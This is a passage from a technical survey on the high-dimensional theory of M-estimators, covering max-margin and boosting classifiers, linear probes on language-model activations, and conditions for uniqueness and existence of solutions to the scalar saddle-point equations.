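The optimal value is the margin, the smallest score in favor of the correct label across the training observations. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found the limits of the margin and the test error in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*.

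To see how, ask whether a given margin k > 0 is attainable. It is exactly when some x has no shortfalls (k − yᵢaᵢᵀx)₊, where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The length of the vector of shortfalls is a maximum over dual vectors,

max over u ≥ 0, ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of Σᵢ uᵢ(k − yᵢaᵢᵀx),

so minimising it over x gives a min-max problem that contains A only in a bilinear term. The sphere ‖x‖ = √p is not convex, but one can replace it by the ball, since lengthening x only increases a positive margin. Now split A as before, and let c be the cosine of the angle between x and x₀. Divided by √n, the auxiliary cost tends to

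√(E[(k − cYQ − √(1 − c²)·G)₊²]) − √((1 − c²)/δ).

If this is positive for every c, no x attains the margin k, and if it is negative for some c, some x does. The limiting margin k\* is the value at which the minimum over c is zero, and the minimising c\* gives the test error, Pr(c\*YQ + √(1 − c\*²)·G ≤ 0). The formula also holds for other label probabilities, as long as they vary continuously with aᵢᵀx₀ and meet a mild condition that keeps the labels noisy.

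If the labels are coin flips, then YQ is standard normal and the first term does not depend on c. The best choice is c = 0, and k\* solves E[(k + G)₊²] = 1/δ. Elizabeth Gardner obtained this equation in 1988 by the replica method. The table compares coin-flip labels with logistic labels of the same strength as above.

| Labels | δ | Margin k\* | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 | 0.47 | 50% |
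| Coin flips | 0.5 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Logistic, γ² = 5 | 1 | 0.64 | 37% |
| Logistic, γ² = 5 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 40% |

Halving the number of observations per parameter increases both the margin and the error. A classifier fitted to pure noise at δ = 0.5 has a larger margin than one fitted to informative labels at δ = 1, contrary to the usual intuition that large margins mean good generalisation. Montanari and colleagues examine the standard upper bound on the error, 4/(k\*√δ), which is above 6 for the third row. Even without the factor 4, the bound exceeds 1 throughout their isotropic examples, so it doesn't restrict the error, which is a probability.

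Their simulations with p = 800 closely match the limiting margin and error. They also consider a case in which extra features do help. The labels depend equally on 800 features, and there are 400 observations. The classifier uses only the first p features, and the omitted ones act as label noise. Once the data are separable, the test error falls as p grows to 800, then rises as features that carry no information are added.

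For features with a general covariance matrix, the single cosine is no longer enough, and the formula involves a system of three equations. Montanari and colleagues use a convex problem over functions to prove that the system's solution is unique, and they regard this proof as the main technical difficulty in their work.

### The ℓ1 margin and boosting

Boosting combines many simple classifiers, called weak learners, into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, its best-known form, repeatedly reweights the training observations towards those it has misclassified. With very small steps on separable data it converges to the direction that maximises a different margin,

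max over Σⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ 1 of min over i of yᵢaᵢᵀx,

where the features are the outputs of the weak learners. Liang and Sur (2020), in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, derived the limit of this ℓ1 margin, after suitable scaling, for Gaussian features with a diagonal covariance.

The split along x₀ works as before, but the next step changes because the constraint on Σⱼ|xⱼ| favours the coordinate axes. In the ordinary maximum-margin problem, the constraint was a ball, which is the same in every direction, so only the angle to x₀ mattered. Minimising the new auxiliary problem coordinate by coordinate again gives soft thresholding, applied to a multiple of the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise. The formula therefore depends on the whole distribution of the true coefficients, and many fitted coefficients are zero.

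Liang and Sur solve a system of nonlinear equations and obtain both the margin and the test error from the solution. They also find how many iterations boosting needs before it stays close to the limiting classifier. Other things being equal, adding features reduces that number because it increases the margin, which speeds up the optimisation. Similar results hold for norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Liang and Sur conclude that the ℓ1 margin drives the generalisation of boosting. This is compatible with what Montanari and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. In Liang and Sur's formula, the error depends on both the margin and δ, through equations that also contain the signal strength, so the margin alone still does not rank two classifiers trained at different values of δ.

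### Probes on a language model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as sarcasm, from a trained language model's internal activations. The normalised coefficients of a linear probe also give a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations can steer what the model writes. An activation vector has thousands of entries, and there are often no more labelled examples than entries, so the proportional regime is a natural description of this setting.

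Gao and colleagues' method, RAPTOR, is logistic regression with a squared penalty whose strength is chosen on held-out data. They tested it on six language models and six datasets, fitting a separate probe at each layer. At the layer selected by validation, RAPTOR's mean accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.4% for xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, and 82.7% for the difference between class means. Some penalty is hard to avoid because the unpenalised fit does not exist when a linear classifier reaches zero training error, which happened at 152 of 168 layers in a separate check.

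They use the scalar equations to explain what the penalty does. The theory predicts that accuracy depends on the probe only through mγ/s and that this ratio need not change monotonically with λ, as in the numerical example above, where a moderate penalty beats both extremes. It also makes a prediction about stability. By symmetry, the orthogonal parts of two probes trained on independent datasets are themselves nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between the probes tends to

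m²γ²/(m²γ² + s²).

In the example this is 0.71 for maximum likelihood, 0.74 for λ = 0.2 and 0.67 for the difference of means.

The measured stability agrees in part. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the data each time, and averaged the cosines. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. But the difference of means scored 0.99, the highest of all. The formula does not cover this experiment, because any two refits share most of their data, and therefore much of their noise, and because real activations are far from isotropic.

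They tested the theory more directly by varying the number of training examples at a fixed layer, for two models, three datasets and two layers each. They compared the measured accuracy with a prediction from the formula for classification error. Across the 12 settings, the median rank correlation was 0.86 and the median linear correlation was 0.90.

This is weaker support than it sounds. Gao and colleagues estimated the ratio mγ/s from the probe's own scores, using a second classifier in place of the unknown truth, rather than solving the three equations for m and s. Their experiment therefore tests the last step of the theory, not how δ and λ determine the fit. For each setting, they also reported the penalty strength that gave the highest rank correlation. Accuracy usually improves with more data, so almost any prediction that rises with n would correlate well over six sample sizes. Because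 p was fixed within each comparison, the experiment cannot distinguish a dependence on n/p from a dependence on n alone. A sharper test would compare layers of different widths at the same δ, with predictions computed from the equations before fitting the probe.

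## When is the saddle point unique?

Deriving an error from the optimal value requires a single best error scale α, and several of the theorems so far assume that there is one. "Unique" can refer to the optimal value, to α, or to the whole saddle point, and different predictions require different kinds of uniqueness.

### Value, error scale and saddle point

The minimised training cost converges to the optimal value of the scalar problem, which is unique by definition, so this limit needs no uniqueness condition. The limit of the squared error also requires that only one α attain the optimal value. The other coordinates can then take several values without affecting the error.

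Some predictions do depend on the other coordinates. For example, the lasso sets a coefficient to zero when its noisy version lies within λα/τ_h of zero. If τ_h could take two values at the same α, the formula would give two fractions of zero coefficients.

| Prediction | What has to be unique |
|---|---|
| Minimum of the training cost | Only the optimal value |
| Squared error of the parameters, or of predictions on new data | α |
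| Error rate of a linear classifier | The ratio of alignment to spread, m/s |
| Share of coefficients that the lasso sets to zero | α and the threshold λα/τ_h |
| Squared error when an adversary perturbs the inputs | α and the length of the fitted vector |

### Saddle points form a product set

Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both saddle points of a function F, with x minimised and y maximised. Applying the definition four times gives

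F(x₁, y₂) ≤ F(x₁, y₁) ≤ F(x₂, y₁) ≤ F(x₂, y₂) ≤ F(x₁, y₂).

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same value, so all four values are equal. The mixed pair (x₁, y₂) is then also a saddle point, because F(x₁, y) ≤ F(x₁, y₁) = F(x₁, y₂) for any y, and F(x, y₂) ≥ F(x₂, y₂) = F(x₁, y₂) for any x. So any optimal x paired with any optimal y is a saddle point, and the set of saddle points is a product X\* × Y\*.

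This holds for any function. If F is convex-concave, X\* and Y\* are also convex, because the points of X\* minimise the function max over y of F(x, y), which is convex in x. A scalar problem therefore has no optimal error scale, exactly one, or a whole interval of them.

The product structure also makes it easier to prove that the optimal x is unique, because it is enough to show that F is strictly convex in x at one optimal y. Every optimal x minimises F at that y, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. There may still be several optimal values of y. For example, (1 + y)x² with y between 0 and 1 is strictly convex in x for each y, but its saddle points are x = 0 with any y in the interval.

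Least absolute deviations does the same when it recovers the parameters exactly. In the earlier example with δ = 2 and 90% of the noise entries equal to zero, the optimal α is 0. Any β for which the objective's slope in α is nonnegative at α = 0 gives a saddle point. By a short calculation, these values of β lie between about 0.67 and 1.44, and the slope is largest at β ≈ 1.09.

The ambiguity also exists in the original problem. Each entry of the dual vector u is a slope of |r| at a residual, and at a zero residual that slope can be anything from −1 to 1. Optimality requires Aᵀu = 0, which gives p equations in about 1.8p free entries. Many dual vectors with different norms satisfy these equations, and all certify the same error of zero.

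### Why averaging makes the envelope strictly convex

The main sufficient condition for a unique α, from Thrampoulidis and colleagues, is that the expected Moreau envelope L(α, τ) is jointly strictly convex. This can hold even when the loss is not strictly convex.

This is a little surprising, because the envelope itself is never strictly convex in its two arguments. Let v = prox(u; τ), and let c = (u − v)/τ, which is a slope of the loss at v. Now increase τ by t and u by tc. The ratio (u + tc − v)/(τ + t) is still c, so v is still the minimiser, and the envelope equals

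½(τ + t)c² + ℓ(v).

This is linear in t. From every point there is a direction in which the graph is straight.

In the scalar problem u is αG + Z, so changing α by a moves u by aG, which differs from draw to draw. Where the envelope curves, the graph stays straight only if aG = tc. The average is straight only if this holds for almost every such draw. But c depends only on the sum αG + Z, and if Z takes at least two values, the same sum arises from different values of G. Then aG must equal the same tc for different values of G, which requires a = 0. Then tc = 0 too, and since c cannot vanish throughout a region where the envelope curves, t = 0, so the average is not straight in any direction.

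For a concrete case, take ℓ(r) = |r| and move from α = 2, τ = 1 to α = 4, τ = 3. The table gives the envelope at αG + Z for two draws:

| Draw | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 1, Z = 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| G = 1, Z = −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

The graph is straight for Z = 1. For Z = −3, the midpoint value is well below the average of the two end values. Each envelope is convex, so no draw can bend the other way. If draws like Z = −3 have positive probability, the expected envelope's midpoint value is therefore also below the average of its end values.

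Squared loss shows how much the noise matters. There

L(α, τ) = (α² + σ²)/(2(1 + τ)) − σ²/2,

and the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is σ²/(1 + τ)⁴. This is positive exactly when there is noise. Without noise, doubling both α and 1 + τ doubles L, so the function is linear along those rays.

The theorem has one condition on the loss and one on the noise, besides the requirement that the slopes of ℓ at αG + Z have finite mean square:

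- The loss has a corner somewhere, or its derivative strictly increases on some interval.
- The noise takes at least two values, and its density is continuous apart from point masses.

Almost every convex loss with its minimum at 0 satisfies the condition on the loss. The only exceptions are the zero loss and quite contrived ones, such as a loss whose derivative is Cantor's staircase function. One short curved stretch or a single corner is enough to satisfy the condition, because G has positive density on the whole line, so αG + Z reaches that part of the loss wherever it is.

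The same reasoning works for logistic regression, where mγYQ + sG replaces αG + Z. A straight direction would require some combination aγYQ + bG to equal tc for almost every draw. Since c depends only on mγYQ + sG, the combination would have to be a multiple of that sum. The multiple must be zero because the sum is unbounded, while the slopes of the logistic loss lie between −1 and 0. So if the problem has a saddle point with β and s positive, m and s are unique, including with the lasso penalty, where Salehi and colleagues had to assume uniqueness.

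### From the envelope to the error scale

The scalar cost contains the envelope as δL(α, τ_g/β), and its other terms are convex in (α, τ_g), so the cost is strictly convex in (α, τ_g) for any β > 0. By the product argument, α is then unique if at least one saddle point has β > 0. The penalty need not be strictly convex, so this result covers the lasso penalty and the case with no penalty.

If β = 0, the loss drops out of the scalar problem. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the optimal values of α are then unbounded. Their theorem accordingly says that α is unique if the set of optimal α is bounded, and they assume the boundedness. They expected it to follow from simple conditions on the loss, the penalty, δ and the two distributions, but left those conditions to later work. (A technical point is that the best τ_g may be reached only in the limit τ_g → 0. They cover this case by extending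 L to τ = 0, where it is still strictly convex in α.)

Bellec and Koriyama remove the assumption for Lipschitz losses, meaning losses with bounded slopes, such as Huber's. With no penalty, they require δ > 1, a loss minimised only at 0, and noise that is not always zero. They replace the min-max problem by a minimisation over functions v of G and Z, where v stands for the residual minus the noise:

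minimise E[ℓ(v + Z) − ℓ(Z)] subject to √(1 − 1/δ)·‖v‖ ≤ E[vG], with ‖v‖² = E[v²].

This has infinitely many unknowns, but nothing is maximised any more. They show that a minimiser exists and is unique, and that if it is not zero, the Lagrange multiplier μ of the constraint is unique too. The scalars follow from these two objects:

α = ‖v‖/√(1 − 1/δ) and κ = ‖v‖/μ.

So in this case the stationary equations have exactly one solution. The result extends to penalised estimators, for which α, β, κ and ν are all unique whenever δ is below the threshold for perfect recovery. The error scale α is also unique above the threshold, but β need not be when α = 0, as in the least absolute deviations example.

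### Least squares above, at and below δ = 1

Least squares without a penalty shows everything that can happen. With σ = 1 the scalar problem is

min over α ≥ 0, max over β ≥ 0 of βd(α) − β²/2, where d(α) = √δ·√(α² + 1) − α.

For δ > 1, d is strictly convex and its minimum, √(δ − 1), is positive. The saddle point is unique in every coordinate, including the two variables already eliminated:

α = τ_g = 1/√(δ − 1) and β = τ_h = √(δ − 1).

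At δ = 1, d(α) = √(α² + 1) − α, which is about 0.05 at α = 10 and 0.005 at α = 100. Its infimum is 0, but no α attains it, so d has no minimizer even though it is strictly convex. The fit still exists when n = p, with x̂ − x₀ = A⁻¹z. However, the smallest singular value of A is of order 1/p, and the squared error per parameter typically grows in proportion to p, so an infinite limit is correct.

For δ < 1, d(α) is zero or negative as soon as

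α² ≥ δ/(1 − δ).

The best β is then 0, and so is the cost. Every such α is optimal, so the saddle points are the pairs (α, 0) with α in a half-line. The half-line starts at α² = 1 when δ = ½ and at α² = 9 when δ = 0.9. The expected envelope is strictly convex here too, since the noise has variance 1, but this doesn't make the saddle point unique because β = 0 removes the envelope from the cost. The boundedness assumption rules out this case.

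The half-line corresponds to the infinitely many x that satisfy y = Ax exactly. Among their errors w = x − x₀, the shortest is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹z. A standard formula for Gaussian matrices gives its mean squared length per parameter as n/(p − n − 1), which tends to δ/(1 − δ). Adding vectors that A sends to zero produces errors of every greater length. So even without uniqueness, the scalar problem predicts that no exact fit has a squared error per parameter below δ/(1 − δ) in the limit.

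### How a small ridge penalty selects one fit

Now add the penalty λx²/2 for each coefficient, with true coefficients of mean 0 and variance 1. The fit no longer reproduces the data exactly, so β is positive and strict convexity applies again. For δ = ½ and σ = 1, the ridge formula gives:

| λ | Squared error α² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 |
| 0.1 | 1.086 |
| 0.01 | 1.427 |
| 0.001 | 1.492 |
| → 0 | 1.5 |

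At λ = 0.01, β is only about 0.02, but that is enough to single out one α. As λ → 0 the error for general δ < 1 tends to

(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ).

This is the error of the exact fit with the shortest coefficient vector, which ridge regression approaches. The data do not determine x₀ in p − n of the p directions, and the shortest fit puts zero there, which adds 1 − δ to the error. The noise adds δ/(1 − δ).

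The selected fit is not the best of the exact fits. At δ = ½ its error is 1.5, while the exact fit nearest to x₀ has error 1, though finding that fit requires knowing x₀. Setting every coefficient to zero also gives error 1. A different vanishing penalty would generally select a different exact fit with a different error. At λ = 0 the scalar problem does not determine which exact fit an algorithm returns, so it cannot predict the error.

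### What published theorems guarantee

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study fits that minimise the worst-case squared loss when an adversary can move each input by a distance of up to ε. The worst-case loss on one observation is (|yᵢ − aᵢᵀx| + ε‖x‖)²/2. Their theorem states that the solution of their scalar problem is unique in all five variables for every δ > 0 when ε > 0, and for δ > 1 when ε = 0.

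These conditions fit the least-squares cases. At ε = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, which needs δ > 1, and for positive ε the term ε‖x‖ penalises long coefficient vectors much as ridge does. The extra uniqueness matters for the error on perturbed inputs, which depends on ‖x̂‖ as well as on the clean-input error α² + σ². Javanmard and colleagues' formula for ‖x̂‖ contains β and τ_g. For adversarially trained classifiers, the corresponding guarantee covers only the minimised variables.

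*Sub-optimality of the Naive Mean Field approximation for proportional high-dimensional Linear Regression* (Qiu, 2023) studies naive mean field, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by a distribution under which the coefficients are independent. For many priors, finding the means of the best such distribution amounts to minimising squared loss plus a convex separable penalty, so the two-scalar problem for squared loss applies. Qiu proves that the maximised variable β is unique and positive, but assumes that τ is unique. The error formula needs τ to be unique because the squared error depends on it through α² = τ² − σ².

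In fact the assumption isn't needed. For fixed β > 0, the two-scalar cost depends on τ through three terms:

√δ·βσ²/(2τ) + √δ·βτ/2 + E[min over w of { √δ·βw²/(2τ) − βHw + λf(X₀ + w) }].

The σ²/τ term is strictly convex in τ when there is noise, and the next term is linear in τ. Inside the expectation, w²/τ is jointly convex in w and τ, and the penalty is convex in w, so minimising over w leaves a convex function of τ. The sum is therefore strictly convex in τ, and since the optimal β is positive, the optimal τ is unique.

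The argument also covers the lasso and any other convex separable penalty with squared loss, as long as the saddle point has β > 0. Qiu reports numerical signs that the stationary equations can have several solutions. But with a convex penalty, any positive solution is a saddle point, so there can be only one positive solution.

### Models with several outputs

Multinomial regression extends logistic regression to k + 1 classes by estimating a p × k matrix of coefficients. The scalars of the two-class problem then become k × k matrices. The alignment becomes a matrix M, which describes how the fitted coefficient vectors line up with the true ones. The spread becomes a positive semidefinite matrix K, where K² is the covariance of the remaining part of the fitted scores. A symmetric matrix S replaces κ. Counting the repeated entries of K and S only once, there are 2k² + k unknown numbers, which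 is 3 for two classes and 171 for ten.

Uniqueness for such models is the subject of a theorem by Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*. Their method doesn't use the CGMT. They bound the expected number of local minima with given properties, using the Kac–Rice formula for the expected number of zeros of a random function. For convex losses with a ridge penalty, possibly zero, the possible limits of the fit correspond to the minimisers of

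C(K, M) = min over u of E[ℓ(Kz₁ + Mz₀ + u)] + (λ/2)·Tr(K² + MMᵀ), subject to E[uuᵀ] ≤ K²/δ.

Here z₁ and z₀ are independent standard normal vectors, and the loss also depends on z₀ and the noise through the label. The sum Kz₁ + Mz₀ is the vector of scores for a new observation, and u is the adjustment that training makes to the scores of its own data. The inequality means that K²/δ − E[uuᵀ] is positive semidefinite. The function C is convex, and Asgari and colleagues give three alternative conditions for a unique minimiser:

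- With λ > 0, a minimiser exists and is unique.
- With λ = 0 and a loss that is strictly convex in the scores, either there is exactly one minimiser or every minimising sequence diverges.
- If the loss is strictly convex only near some point, for a set of true scores and noise values that has positive probability, the minimiser is unique provided that one exists with K positive definite and that the best S for it is also positive definite.

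The last condition suits losses that are exactly linear for large residuals. It assumes that a solution exists, much as Thrampoulidis and colleagues assume boundedness. Multinomial regression without a penalty falls under the condition on strictly convex losses, and it diverges when a linear classifier can separate the data.

That condition needs δ ≥ 1, although the theorem omits this requirement. Squared loss is strictly convex, but its saddle point is not unique when δ < 1. With a single output, noise of variance 1 and M equal to its true value, u = Z − Kz₁ fits the data exactly. Its mean square is 1 + K², which the constraint allows whenever K² ≥ δ/(1 − δ). These are the same infinitely many exact fits as before. The loss depends only on the fitted scores of the training data, and when δ < 1 many pairs (K, M) can produce the same scores. Asgari and colleagues do note elsewhere in the paper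 that their method needs changes when there are fewer observations than parameters and no suitable penalty.

When the solution is unique and the fit satisfies some regularity conditions, the error converges to its limit, and the probability that it differs from this limit by more than a fixed tolerance decreases exponentially in n. Without uniqueness, the theorem still restricts the possible limits to the minimisers of C.

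## When does the scalar problem have a solution at all?

A convex function need not reach its infimum, so the existence of an optimal error scale needs its own proof. Optimise the scalar cost over every variable except α, and call the result M(α). This is a convex function on the half-line α ≥ 0, and Bellec and Koriyama distinguish three outcomes:

- M is lowest at α = 0. The error per parameter tends to zero, and in many cases the fit equals x₀ exactly (perfect recovery).
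- M is lowest at some positive α\*. The error tends to α\*², and the stationary equations hold.
- M has no minimiser. Either the M-estimator does not exist, or its error grows without bound.

Unpenalised least squares with noise gives the second outcome for δ > 1 and the third at δ = 1.

### The threshold for perfect recovery

Bellec and Koriyama prove uniqueness for the linear model without a penalty, assuming that δ > 1, that the noise is not always zero, and that the loss is convex, has bounded slopes and is minimised only at 0. These conditions also rule out the third outcome. The slopes are bounded so that the result covers heavy-tailed noise. Least squares with Cauchy noise, for example, has no finite limiting error.

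Which of the other two outcomes occurs depends on δ. The true parameters x₀ minimise the training loss exactly when there is a vector u with Aᵀu = 0 whose entries uᵢ are slopes of ℓ at the noise values zᵢ. The solutions of Aᵀu = 0 form a randomly oriented subspace of dimension n − p. Rescaling u preserves the equation, so it is enough to check whether this subspace meets the cone generated by the possible slope vectors.

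Amelunxen and colleagues' work on cones answers this. A random subspace and a cone almost certainly share a nonzero vector if their statistical dimensions add up to clearly more than n, and almost certainly do not if the sum is clearly less. As Bellec and Koriyama show, the statistical dimension of the slope cone, divided by n, tends to 1 − D_ℓ, where

D_ℓ = inf over t > 0 of E[dist(G, t∂ℓ(Z))²].

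Here ∂ℓ(Z) is the set of slopes of ℓ at Z, and dist is the distance from G to the nearest point of the scaled set. The subspace contributes 1 − 1/δ. Perfect recovery therefore needs (1 − D_ℓ) + (1 − 1/δ) > 1, or

δ > δ_perfect = 1/(1 − D_ℓ).

The probability that x̂ = x₀ tends to one above this threshold and to zero below it. Below the threshold, α\* is positive and the stationary equations have exactly one positive solution.

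### Half the noise entries equal to zero

For ℓ(r) = |r|, the slope at a nonzero noise value is 1 or −1, and at zero it can be anything in between. If a share s of the noise entries is nonzero,

D_ℓ = min over t ≥ 0 of { s(1 + t²) + (1 − s)·E[max(|G| − t, 0)²] }.

This is the formula that gave the statistical dimension for sparse parameters, with corrupted observations in place of nonzero coefficients. For s = ½ the minimum is at t ≈ 0.436, where the two terms are about 0.595 and 0.236. So D_ℓ ≈ 0.831 and

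δ_perfect ≈ 1/0.169 ≈ 5.9.

With six observations per parameter, least absolute deviations recovers x₀ exactly even though half the observations are corrupted, but with five it fails. The size of the corruption does not matter, because only the signs of the nonzero noise values enter the slopes.

| Share of nonzero noise | δ_perfect, least absolute deviations | δ needed by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
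| 10% | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 5.93 | 2 |
| 80% | 39 | 5 |

If the nonzero noise has a continuous distribution, an exhaustive search succeeds once there are more clean observations than parameters. The gap between the last two columns shows how much worse a convex loss does, and it grows large when most observations are corrupted.

Bellec and Koriyama simulated the first row with p = 500 and 20 repetitions. The error of least absolute deviations reached zero at the predicted δ, while the error of Huber's loss stayed positive throughout. In a second experiment, with n = 100 and Cauchy noise on a varying share of the observations, the theoretical curve cleanly separated the successes from the failures.

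Huber's loss has no corner, so its slope at Z is a single number ℓ′(Z), independent of G. Then E[(G − tℓ′(Z))²] = 1 + t²E[ℓ′(Z)²], which is at least 1, so the threshold is infinite. The threshold is also infinite for least absolute deviations if the noise has a continuous distribution, because the noise then falls on the corner with probability zero. Perfect recovery needs a loss with a corner and noise that falls on it with positive probability.

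### Adding a penalty

With a penalty f, the threshold becomes

δ_perfect = D_f/(1 − D_ℓ),

where D_f is the same quantity as D_ℓ but computed from the slopes of f at X₀. If all the noise is zero, D_ℓ = 0 and this is the noiseless recovery threshold of Amelunxen and colleagues.

For least absolute deviations with a lasso penalty, 10% nonzero coefficients and 30% nonzero noise, D_f ≈ 0.329 and D_ℓ ≈ 0.646, which gives a threshold of about 0.93. Exact recovery is therefore possible with fewer observations than parameters, even when 30% of the observations are corrupted.

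The threshold means something slightly weaker here. Above it, some λ gives x̂ = x₀ with high probability, but a badly chosen λ can still leave a positive error. Below it, no λ works. In simulations with p = 1200 and these proportions, the curve of error against λ stays positive below the threshold and touches zero at the threshold, while above the threshold it is zero over a range of λ.

M has a unique minimiser here too if ℓ and f are both convex with bounded slopes and minimised only at 0, and the noise is not always zero. Also, either f must be differentiable, or f must have finitely many corners and X₀ must be unbounded. Requiring bounded slopes excludes squared loss and the ridge penalty. These exclusions matter less than they might seem to, because ridge regression has a closed-form solution and Miolane and Montanari had already settled the lasso.

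### Estimates that run off to infinity

The losses above grow in both directions, which is why the third outcome never occurs. The logistic loss for a positive label, log(1 + e^(−t)), only decreases as the score t grows, and Koriyama and Bellec (2025), in *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models*, study what happens then. In a single-index model, the distribution of the response yᵢ depends on the features only through aᵢᵀx₀. Logistic and Poisson regression are both examples. The estimator minimises Σᵢ ℓ_y(aᵢᵀx) without a penalty, where the shape of the loss depends on the observed response y = yᵢ:

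| Model | Loss at score t | Responses whose loss grows in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, y = ±1 | log(1 + e^(−yt)) | None |
| Binomial, y successes in q trials | q·log(1 + eᵗ) − yt | 0 < y < q |
| Poisson, y = 0, 1, 2, … | eᵗ − yt | y ≥ 1 |

In Poisson regression, an observation with a count of zero contributes eᵗ, which never reaches its infimum.

The estimator fails to exist when moving in some nonzero direction b never raises any loss. This requires the score aᵢᵀb to be zero if the i-th loss grows in both directions, at most zero if it is increasing, and at least zero if it is decreasing. For logistic regression, this is the condition that a linear classifier can separate the two classes (with ties allowed).

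Whether such a b exists is again a question about a random subspace and a cone. Let Q be the true score aᵢᵀx₀ scaled to variance 1, let Y be the response, and let G be an independent standard normal variable. Define J(t) = E[V²], where

- V = G + tQ if ℓ_Y grows in both directions,
- V = max(G + tQ, 0) if ℓ_Y is increasing,
- V = min(G + tQ, 0) if ℓ_Y is decreasing.

The threshold is δ_exist = 1/(min over t of J(t)). The scalar equations have a unique solution above it and no solution at or below it. The probability that the estimator exists tends to one above the threshold and to zero below it.

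Koriyama and Bellec assume that the losses are differentiable and strictly convex, that for some responses the loss falls in one direction, and that each loss grows at least linearly wherever it grows without bound. They also impose some integrability conditions and require that the estimator can exist with a single feature.

### Why the logistic threshold is 2 for uninformative features

If the features carry no information about the label, Q is independent of Y, and G + tQ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + t² whatever the label is. In logistic regression every loss is one-directional, so V² keeps either the positive or the negative half of this distribution. Each half contributes half of the variance:

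J(t) = (1 + t²)/2.

The minimum is ½, at t = 0, so δ_exist = 2. The proportion of positive labels does not matter.

Thomas Cover found this value in 1965 by counting the ways a hyperplane can split n points. For coin-flip labels, his count shows that the probability of separation is exactly the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than p heads, for every n and p. With p = 100, the probability is about 93% at n = 180, exactly 50% at n = 200 and about 9% at n = 220.

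The same calculation covers the other models. If a share P of the responses has a one-directional loss and the features are uninformative, then 1/δ_exist = 1 − P/2. For binomial data with two trials and success probability ½, P = ½ and the threshold δ_exist falls to 1.33. For Poisson counts with mean 1, P = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 and the threshold is 1.23.

Informative features make the classes easier to separate, which raises the logistic threshold. At the signal strength of the earlier logistic example, γ² = 5, minimising J numerically gives δ_exist ≈ 3.07. This threshold lies between the values used in the earlier examples, δ = 5 for maximum likelihood and δ ≤ 1 for the maximum-margin classifier. Montanari and colleagues had already derived the threshold for general label probabilities as the point where the limiting margin reaches zero.

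For the Poisson model, Koriyama and Bellec drew counts with mean exp(−κaᵢ₁), where aᵢ₁ is a standard normal feature and κ is here the signal strength. They used n = 1,500 observations (the main text gives 1,000) and 20 repetitions for each combination of p/n and κ. They used a linear program to check whether each dataset had a minimiser. The theoretical curve separated the region where nearly all datasets had one from the region where nearly none did. The theory also matched the results of a similar experiment with binomial data, with 1 to 16 trials per observation.

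An estimator can exist and still have large excess risk. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) finds an intermediate range of sample sizes for Poisson regression where the estimator exists with high probability but its excess risk is not yet of the usual order p/n. In logistic regression, the sample size requirements for existence and for excess risk of order p/n coincide, which the paper describes as the exception.

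Bellec (2022) recounts in *Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators with bounded p/n* that, before these results, the equations for logistic maximum likelihood had been proved to have a solution only for uninformative features. Sur and Candès had found that they could solve the equations numerically whenever the estimate existed, but they had no proof.

### Turning the min-max problem into a minimisation

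Both papers by Bellec and Koriyama rely on a minimisation over functions, like the one used to prove uniqueness for losses with bounded slopes. Deriving it from the scalar problem shows what happens to the maximisation.

Start with the linear model and no penalty. After choosing τ_h and dividing by δ, the scalar cost is

L(α, τ_g/β) + βτ_g/(2δ) − αβ/δ.

The Moreau envelope inside L is itself a minimum over a residual. Write that residual as v + Z. The best v can differ for each pair (G, Z), so v is a function of both, and we require E[v²] to be finite. With ‖v‖² = E[v²],

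L(α, κ) = min over v of { ‖v − αG‖²/(2κ) + E[ℓ(v + Z) − ℓ(Z)] }.

Now put κ = τ_g/β and minimise over τ_g. This undoes the identity that split a norm into squares, and leaves

E[ℓ(v + Z) − ℓ(Z)] + (β/√δ)·(‖v − αG‖ − α/√δ),

to be minimised over v and maximised over β. (Convex duality justifies the change of order.) If the last bracket is positive, increasing β sends the cost to infinity. If it is zero or negative, the maximum over β adds nothing. So β does no more than enforce the constraint

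‖v − αG‖ ≤ α/√δ,

and the min-max structure is gone.

We can remove α as well. Squaring the constraint gives (1 − 1/δ)α² − 2α·E[vG] + ‖v‖² ≤ 0, a quadratic inequality that some α ≥ 0 satisfies exactly when

√(1 − 1/δ)·‖v‖ ≤ E[vG].

The remaining problem, stated earlier, is to minimise E[ℓ(v + Z) − ℓ(Z)] under this constraint. Geometrically, the angle between v and G is at most arcsin(1/√δ). The allowed functions v form a cone around G that narrows with more data, from a half-angle of 45° at δ = 2 to 30° at δ = 4.

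This gives the right answer for least squares, even though the loss has unbounded slopes. With v = aG − bZ, the constraint becomes a² ≥ (δ − 1)b²σ². At equality, twice the cost is δb²σ² − 2bσ², which is lowest at b = 1/δ, so ‖v‖² = σ²/δ. Equality also gives the quadratic a single solution, α = ‖v‖/√(1 − 1/δ), so α² = σ²/(δ − 1), as before. At δ = 2 and σ = 1, the minimiser is v = (G − Z)/2, and the residual v + Z is half the prediction error G + Z.

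### From the Lagrange multiplier to the scalar equations

Suppose the function problem has a minimiser v that is not zero. The first-order (KKT) conditions then give a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0, the rate at which the minimum of the objective would fall if the constraint were loosened. If μ were zero, v would minimise the objective without the constraint, so every residual would be zero and v would equal −Z. But Z is independent of G, so −Z has no correlation with G and violates the constraint. Hence μ > 0, and the constraint holds with equality.

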